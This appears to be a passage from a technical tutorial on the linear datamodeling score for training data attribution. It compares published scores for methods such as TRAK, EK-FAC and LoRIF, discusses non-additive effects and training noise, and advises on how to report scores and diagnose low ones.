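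Min and colleagues tested GRASP by retraining a language model with 50 million parameters on subsets of a pool of web text. They used the negative loss on sets of questions as the output. GRASP's Spearman correlation averaged 0.361 over five question sets, compared with 0.174 for TracIn and 0.118 for TRAK.

Without the terms based on the vectors, GRASP's correlation fell from 0.360 to 0.086. This drop may overstate the value of interactions, for two reasons. The first part of the squared length, Σ‖φᵢ‖², is additive because it gives each document a fixed number, so some of the gain from the vector terms may come from better individual scores. The additive version of GRASP also did worse than TracIn and TRAK, so it had more room for improvement than a stronger additive method would have.

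On SciQ, a set of science questions, Min and colleagues compared the two versions at several subset fractions:

| Share of data kept | Additive version | Full GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.292 | 0.516 |
| 0.50 | 0.285 | 0.503 |
| 0.80 | 0.165 | 0.490 |
| 0.90 | 0.254 | 0.447 |
| 0.95 | 0.065 | 0.279 |
| 0.99 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

The advantage disappears when the subsets contain 99% of the data, as one would expect if small changes have nearly additive effects. But the individual figures look noisy. For example, the correlation for BM25, a keyword-search formula, fell from 0.187 to −0.688 when the subsets grew from 90% to 95% of the data.

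### Random subsets and chosen groups

The usual defense of additivity is that it only has to work for the subsets in the evaluation. A random half of a large dataset contains about half of every cluster of similar examples, so the number from each cluster varies by only a few examples between subsets. A sum can often predict the effect of such differences fairly well. The high correlations for datamodels and MAGIC support this defense.

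The additive assumption may not hold for groups of examples chosen because they are similar. Suppose the training set contains five copies of an image, and any one of them is enough to raise the output by 1. The best additive weights at α = 0.5 are 1/16 for each copy. These weights predict that removing all five from the full dataset lowers the output by 0.31, but it actually falls by 1. They predict that removing four lowers it by 0.25, but it doesn't change. A standard evaluation hardly tests the first case, because only about three in 100 random half-size subsets lack all five copies.

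Saunshi and colleagues describe another case where adding up influences fails, a network that classifies a query correctly only if it has seen enough related examples. Suppose there are 20 related images, the network needs at least 11 of them, and each is in the training subset with probability 0.9. One image matters only if exactly ten of the other 19 are present, so its average influence on the probability of a correct classification is about 0.00003. The influences of ten images add up to about 0.0003, but removing all ten leaves at most ten related images, so the network always misclassifies the query.

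If the probability of the right answer instead rises along a logistic curve with the number of related images, the margin is exactly additive in the images, which is another reason to record margins. But recording margins doesn't solve the problem of duplicates if the margin stops rising after the first copy.

Experiments with chosen groups give mixed results. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 training images from CIFAR-10, choosing them in five ways, such as taking the images most similar to the query. Their additive datamodels predicted the changes in margin with a Spearman correlation of 0.98, and 0.94 on a collection of satellite images. This is good evidence that sums can work for chosen groups, but each correlation combines different queries, group sizes and selection rules. Some rules picked images that help the query and others picked images that hurt it, so the effects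 varied much more than in an LDS evaluation, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

The tensor network experiments had a less favorable result. In a version of the arithmetic task with 24 groups, the datamodels predicted how removing all the groups that taught one step would change the log-probability of the right answer. The linear datamodel's typical error was 2.56 after fitting on 256 subsets and 2.74 after fitting on 1,024, while the tensor-train datamodel's error fell from 2.61 to 1.40.

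An evaluator who cares about groups of similar examples should therefore test them, for example by clustering the training set and drawing subsets that include or leave out whole clusters. The predictions are still sums of individual scores, but the evaluation now shows whether those sums predict the effect of removing a whole cluster. If an attribution method has a much lower linear datamodeling score on these subsets than on random subsets of the same size, adding up its attribution scores for similar examples is risky.

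### Scoring a method that isn't additive

If a method predicts a subset's output directly, the evaluator uses that prediction in place of the sum of scores and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. The noise ceiling and the correction for training noise still apply, but √L is no longer a limit.

It is best to report this correlation separately from the LDS of the method's individual scores, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* does. Min and colleagues call the correlation for direct predictions an LDS, arguing that the term doesn't imply a linear predictor. GRASP's 0.361 is therefore a different quantity from the 0.386 for the kernel datamodel's summed Shapley values, though both papers call their figure an LDS.

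A non-additive method may not have individual scores, but they can be derived in several ways. Shapley values average over subsets of all sizes, so they may be a poor match for an evaluation that uses only half-size subsets. One can instead use the method to predict the outputs of many random subsets of the size used in the evaluation, then fit an additive function to these predictions. This requires no retraining unless the method's predictions do, and it gives the additive scores that best match those predictions at that α. The gap between the direct correlation and the LDS of these scores shows how much the modelled interactions contribute.

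The evaluator should also check whether a method's predictions describe the data that are kept or the data that are removed. For an additive method, switching between the two only reverses the ranking of subsets, because the sum for the removed examples is the total minus the sum for the rest. Min and colleagues point out that this is not true of squared terms, so the two versions of a non-additive method can give rankings that are not exact reversals of each other.

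## Reading and comparing published scores

A published LDS depends on the evaluation as well as the attribution method. Scores from different papers therefore often aren't comparable, even if the papers use the same dataset and the same name for the method. Scores from the same evaluation usually can be compared.

One way to interpret a score is to convert it into the probability of correctly guessing, from the additive predictions, which of two random subsets leads to the higher retrained output. With useless attribution scores, this probability is one half. If predictions and outputs are jointly normal with Pearson correlation r, it is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. The table also gives r², the share of the variance in the retrained outputs that a straight line fitted to the predictions would explain.

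| LDS | Pairs ordered correctly | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 27% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 82% |

The retrained outputs contain training noise, so these figures understate how well a method predicts expected outputs. At the noise level measured on CIFAR-10 with five seeds, even a perfect method would order only about 78% of pairs correctly.

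### The 2023 scores

The first published comparison, by Park and colleagues, gave these scores. The number of trained models each method used is in brackets.

| Dataset | TRAK | TracIn | Influence functions | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20) | 0.056 (20) | 0.037 (1) | 0.199 (5,000) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10) | 0.077 (1) | 0.114 (1) | 0.344 (20,000) |
| ImageNet | 0.188 (100) | 0.008 (1) | 0.037 (20) | 0.145 (30,000) |

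The comparison was meant to show how accurate each method is for the compute it uses, so the scores aren't the best each method can reach. Datamodels can outperform TRAK with enough trained models. TRAK also improves with more models, reaching 0.413 on CIFAR-10 and 0.589 on QNLI with 100.

Even "TRAK with 100 models on CIFAR-10" can refer to more than one score. In other experiments in the same paper, TRAK with 100 models scored 0.355 when it compressed each gradient to 4,000 numbers and 0.308 when it compressed each to 1,000. Someone citing TRAK's CIFAR-10 score from this paper could choose 0.271, 0.308, 0.355 or 0.413.

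### How influence functions recovered

The 2023 table makes influence functions look almost useless for neural networks. On CIFAR-10, a score of 0.037 means ordering about 51% of pairs correctly, after an estimated 20,000 minutes of computation on one GPU. (TRAK took 20 minutes.)

But this version of influence functions used gradients for only the last layer of the network, because the algorithm for inverting the curvature matrix diverged or ran out of memory when Park and colleagues included more layers. In another of their experiments, the same restriction lowered TRAK's score with 100 models from 0.413 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.589 to 0.195 on QNLI. They describe last-layer TRAK as almost equivalent to influence functions, and report that influence functions also reached 0.19 on QNLI.

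EK-FAC, the curvature approximation introduced earlier, made it practical to include the other layers. Bae and colleagues applied it to every layer except the normalization and embedding layers. On FashionMNIST, influence functions then had an LDS of 0.45 with ten models, compared with 0.26 for TRAK, which reverses the 2023 ranking. This shows that the 2023 scores were a poor guide to what influence functions can do. The FashionMNIST network was small and trained on only a tenth of the dataset, so the result may not carry over to ImageNet.

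TracIn probably scores low for a different reason, which is that it doesn't correct for curvature. When Park and colleagues removed the matrix that makes this correction from TRAK's formula, TRAK's LDS on pictures of cats and dogs fell from 0.499 to 0.056. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, found a similar gap with GPT-2 between two methods that use the same kind of compressed gradients. LoGRA, which corrects for curvature, scored 0.312, and GradDot, which only multiplies the gradients together, scored 0.058.

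### Recent scores for GPT-2

Three papers from 2026 report scores for the small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text:

| Method | Quirke and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Vary and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | – | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.394 | 0.464 |
| LoRIF | – | 0.343 | – |
| LoGRA | – | 0.312 | – |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.262 | – |
| GradDot | – | 0.058 | – |
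| Representation similarity | – | 0.010 | – |

LoRIF is a variant of LoGRA that stores each compressed gradient in a more compact form, so it can compress the gradients less beforehand. MAGIC scores so high because it predicts a single training run with a fixed seed.

Comparing scores across columns can be misleading. In the only evaluation in the table that includes both methods, SOURCE scores 0.387 and EK-FAC scores 0.257. EK-FAC's highest score in the table, 0.464, is above SOURCE's highest, 0.387, but it comes from a different evaluation.

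The three EK-FAC scores come from quite different experiments. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 from scratch on WikiText-103, split into about 233,000 passages. Vary and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model on halves of a set of 4,656 passages, in batches of eight. Quirke and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained model, but used batches of 64 and averaged over 50 queries instead of nearly 500.

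Scores can agree closely when the experiments match. Vary and colleagues got 0.464 for EK-FAC, which differs by 0.004 from the score previously reported for the same setup. By comparison, the highest and lowest EK-FAC scores in the table are 0.21 apart.

### What has to match

Before treating a difference between two papers' scores as a difference between methods, it is worth checking the following:

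- The task and training recipe. Two papers can both report a score for "BERT on QNLI" with different models. Park and colleagues removed BERT's final tanh and trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, while Bae and colleagues kept the tanh and used AdamW, a different optimizer.
- The model output. A score for predicting margins isn't comparable with one for predicting losses if the evaluator averages over several seeds.
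- The subset fraction α, which changes both the size of the effects and how nearly they add up.
- The seeds. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues averaged five per subset and Bae and colleagues 20, which raises the noise ceiling from about 0.77 to 0.92 if their networks were as noisy as those of Vary and colleagues. A test with one fixed seed has a different target altogether.
- The size of the attribution ensemble, counted in trained models. In Vary and colleagues' notation, an ensemble of ten "TRAK-20" members contains 200 models, because each member already combines 20.
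- The queries, including how many there are and how the researchers chose them.
- The settings of the attribution method, and how much effort went into tuning them.

The last item can matter more than the choice of method. Li and colleagues tested LoGRA and TrackStar with three levels of gradient compression:

| Storage for compressed gradients | LoGRA | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| 36 GiB | 0.137 | 0.134 |
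| 144 GiB | 0.214 | 0.180 |
| 575 GiB | 0.312 | 0.262 |

LoGRA scores higher than TrackStar in every row, but a comparison of LoGRA at 144 GiB with TrackStar at 575 GiB would show the opposite. LoRIF's score also depends heavily on storage, rising from 0.139 with 4 GiB to 0.343 with 511 GiB. When Li and colleagues ran LoRIF without its compact storage format, using 2.2 TiB, it scored 0.388, close to EK-FAC's 0.394.

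Baselines deserve particular attention because researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the ones they compare it with. Park and colleagues compressed TracIn's gradients to between 500 and 1,000 numbers to make the calculation feasible. Bae and colleagues used the full gradients to try to improve TracIn's score.

Released code may also differ from the code that produced the published scores. LoRIF's public version uses a different rule to set the damping, a constant that stabilizes the curvature calculation, because Li and colleagues found the new rule more stable.

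### A gap that ensemble size and seeds could explain

EK-FAC scores 0.464 in one GPT-2 evaluation and 0.257 in another. We can use the formulas for training noise and attribution ensembles to roughly estimate how much of this gap could come from averaging alone.

Vary and colleagues, who report the higher score, used ten attribution models and five seeds per subset. Quirke and colleagues don't state how many attribution models they used. Suppose they used one attribution model and one retraining per subset, and that both evaluations used half-size subsets.

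1. An LDS of 0.464 converts to a Pearson correlation of 0.481.
2. The median noise-to-signal ratio on WikiText-2 is λ = 0.39, so the noise-free correlation is 0.481 × √(1 + 0.39/5) = 0.500.
3. With one seed, the correlation would be 0.500/√1.39 = 0.424, or an LDS of 0.41.
4. The FashionMNIST scores for influence functions imply a noise ratio of about c = 1.6 for a single attribution model. If c is the same here, going from ten models to one multiplies the correlation by √((1 + 1.6/10)/(1 + 1.6)) = 0.668.
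5. The result is 0.424 × 0.668 = 0.283, which converts to an LDS of 0.27.

The predicted score of 0.27 is close to the observed 0.257, so the gap is not evidence that one team implemented EK-FAC better. Most of the drop comes from the ensemble. With five seeds and one attribution model, the predicted score would be 0.31.

This calculation doesn't prove that averaging caused the gap. The value of c comes from networks with random starting parameters, and it may be lower for GPT-2 models that all start from the same checkpoint. With c = 0.5, the predicted score would be 0.34, leaving a difference of about 0.08 that would have to come from the batch size, the queries or something else. Computing EK-FAC scores from one model and testing them on the outputs that Vary and colleagues published would show how much the ensemble matters.

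The error bars aren't enough to compare published scores, because they don't cover differences in protocol. They may also measure different sources of error. Quirke and colleagues resampled the retrained models to get their intervals, while Li and colleagues resampled the queries, so their "± 0.012" leaves out the error from using only 100 subsets.

### Variation between queries

A method with an LDS of 0.4 might have a score near 0.4 for every query, or 0.8 for half of them and 0 for the rest. The difference matters to a user who wants to explain one particular output.

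Park and colleagues plotted TRAK's LDS for individual pictures of cats and dogs, on axes that run from about 0.1 to 0.9. With 100 subsets, the standard deviation of a single query's score from random error is at most about 0.1, so chance is unlikely to explain such a wide spread. TRAK also tended to score higher on the pictures where datamodels scored higher, which suggests that some queries are easier to predict whatever the method. The model's outputs on these queries may contain less training noise, or may depend on training examples whose effects are closer to additive.

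A low linear datamodeling score for one query is weak evidence that its attribution scores are wrong, because the model's output for that query may be noisy. Comparing the score with the query's noise ceiling helps distinguish noise from an inaccurate method.

Subtracting the variance due to random error from the observed variance gives an estimate of the real variance between queries. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.17 across queries and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 0.08, the estimated real standard deviation is √(0.17² − 0.08²) = 0.15. Without the subtraction, an evaluation with few subsets would make any method look inconsistent across queries. With ten subsets, for example, a method that was equally good on every query would still show a standard deviation of roughly 0.3.

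The average LDS for a group of queries is often more useful than the overall average. A developer debugging a classifier mostly cares about its mistakes, which may be only 5% of the test set and hardly affect the overall LDS. Someone with a few important queries can add them to the evaluation without retraining more models.

### What a high score doesn't show

The LDS ignores the scale of the predictions, so a high score doesn't show that predicted effects are the right size. It also doesn't show that a method can find the few most influential examples. Suppose 100 of 50,000 training examples each have an influence of 10 or −10 on a query, and the others have an influence of 1 or −1, with equal numbers of each sign. Each example's contribution to the variance across random subsets is proportional to its squared influence. The 100 strongest examples contribute 100 × 10² = 10,000 and the others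 49,900, so the strong ones account for only 17% of the variance. A method that gets every weak influence right but scores all 100 strong examples as zero would have a noise-free Pearson correlation of √0.83 = 0.91. A method that gets the strong influences right and scores the rest as zero would have a correlation of 0.41, although it is much more useful for finding the examples behind a prediction.

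SOURCE's results on CIFAR-10 show that a method can be best at one of the two abilities without being best at the other. It did best in the removal test but didn't have the highest LDS when scores were averaged over ten models. The contrast may be weaker than it looks, because SOURCE did have the highest LDS when each method used a single model, and Bae and colleagues don't say whether the removal test used one model or ten.

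Li and colleagues found closer agreement between LDS and their "tail-patch" test. The test trains the finished model for one more step on the examples a method ranks highest for a query, then measures how much the query's probability rises. On GPT-2, this increase grew roughly linearly with LDS across methods and settings, except for representation similarity. Some of the agreement may arise because heavier compression makes any gradient-based method worse at both tests. One extra training step also differs from retraining without the examples.

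A smaller experiment measured the effects of individual examples directly. It fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,024 examples and removed 50 of them one at a time, using 50 seeds with and without each example. LoRIF's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.397 with the measured effects, compared with 0.365 for LoGRA. LoRIF also had the higher LDS, so the two tests agreed here on which method was better, but the 50 examples were chosen at random, not for their influence.

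A high LDS may not carry over to another training recipe either. In their main experiments, Bae and colleagues trained networks nearly to convergence, and influence functions did better than TracIn. When they instead trained on data with 30% corrupted labels or targets and stopped after three epochs, TracIn did better. One likely reason is that influence functions assume the network has reached a minimum of the training loss, which it hasn't after three epochs.

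Extrapolating to larger models is riskier still. Li and colleagues used the tail-patch test instead of the LDS for models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, because calculating the LDS would have taken too much compute. They also measured how well LoRIF's most compact format preserves the gradients of attention layers. It kept 38% of their squared size in GPT-2, 39% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 74% in the 70-billion-parameter one. An approximation that lowers the LDS on GPT-2 could therefore do less or more harm in another model.

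### What to report

A reader needs the following information to interpret an LDS or reproduce it:

- the model, the training set and all training settings, including any change made to the model for the evaluation
- the output and its sign, such as "negative loss per token"
- the subset fraction, the number of subsets, the seeds per subset and whether the subsets share seeds
- the number of queries and how they were chosen
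- for every attribution method, the total number of trained models, the layers included, the gradient compression and the damping, with an account of how these settings were chosen
- the ordinary LDS, with any noise-corrected score listed separately
- the noise ceiling, or the noise-to-signal ratio
- a confidence interval, with a note on whether it comes from resampling subsets, queries or both
- the spread over queries, for instance the 10th and 90th percentiles
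- for a claim that one method beats another, an interval for the difference on the same subsets

Publishing the subset lists and recorded outputs is even more useful, because others can then test their own methods on the same retrained models. The outputs for 100 subsets, five seeds and 2,000 queries take up about 4 megabytes in 32-bit precision.

### Finding the cause of a low score

If a new attribution method has an LDS of 0.15 on CIFAR-10 with one seed per subset, it makes sense to rule out the causes that are quickest to check before blaming the method for the low score.

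1. **Sign and matching errors.** A clearly negative score suggests a reversed sign. A score near zero may mean that the attribution scores don't line up with the right training examples. Running an established method such as EK-FAC through the same code is a good test, because if it also scores far below its usual level, the problem is probably in the evaluation.

2. **Training noise.** One seed per subset isn't enough to measure the noise, so the evaluator trains a second model on each of a few dozen subsets. If the result is λ = 3.43, the ceiling for one seed is a Pearson correlation of 0.48. An LDS of 0.15 converts to a Pearson correlation of 0.157, and dividing by the ceiling gives a noise-free correlation of about 0.33. Noise therefore hides half of the method's accuracy, but a noise-free correlation of 0.33 is still low.

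3. **Effects that don't add up.** If another additive method has a noise-free correlation of 0.65 on the same queries, sums of individual scores can predict these outputs at least that well, so interactions can't explain why the new method reaches only 0.33. If every method does badly, the evaluator can measure the additive share of the variance with pairs of overlapping subsets. Switching from the loss to the margin may also help, as may removing a layer that saturates, though then the score describes a different output or model.

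4. **A weak method.** What remains is the quality of the attribution scores. Averaging them over several models shows how much of the problem is randomness. If two models give a much higher LDS than one, a larger ensemble will probably help further. If they don't, the settings to look at next are the ones that made the largest differences in published comparisons, namely the layers included, the correction for curvature and the amount of gradient compression. A method that still scores low after these changes is probably a poor predictor of retraining for this model and output.
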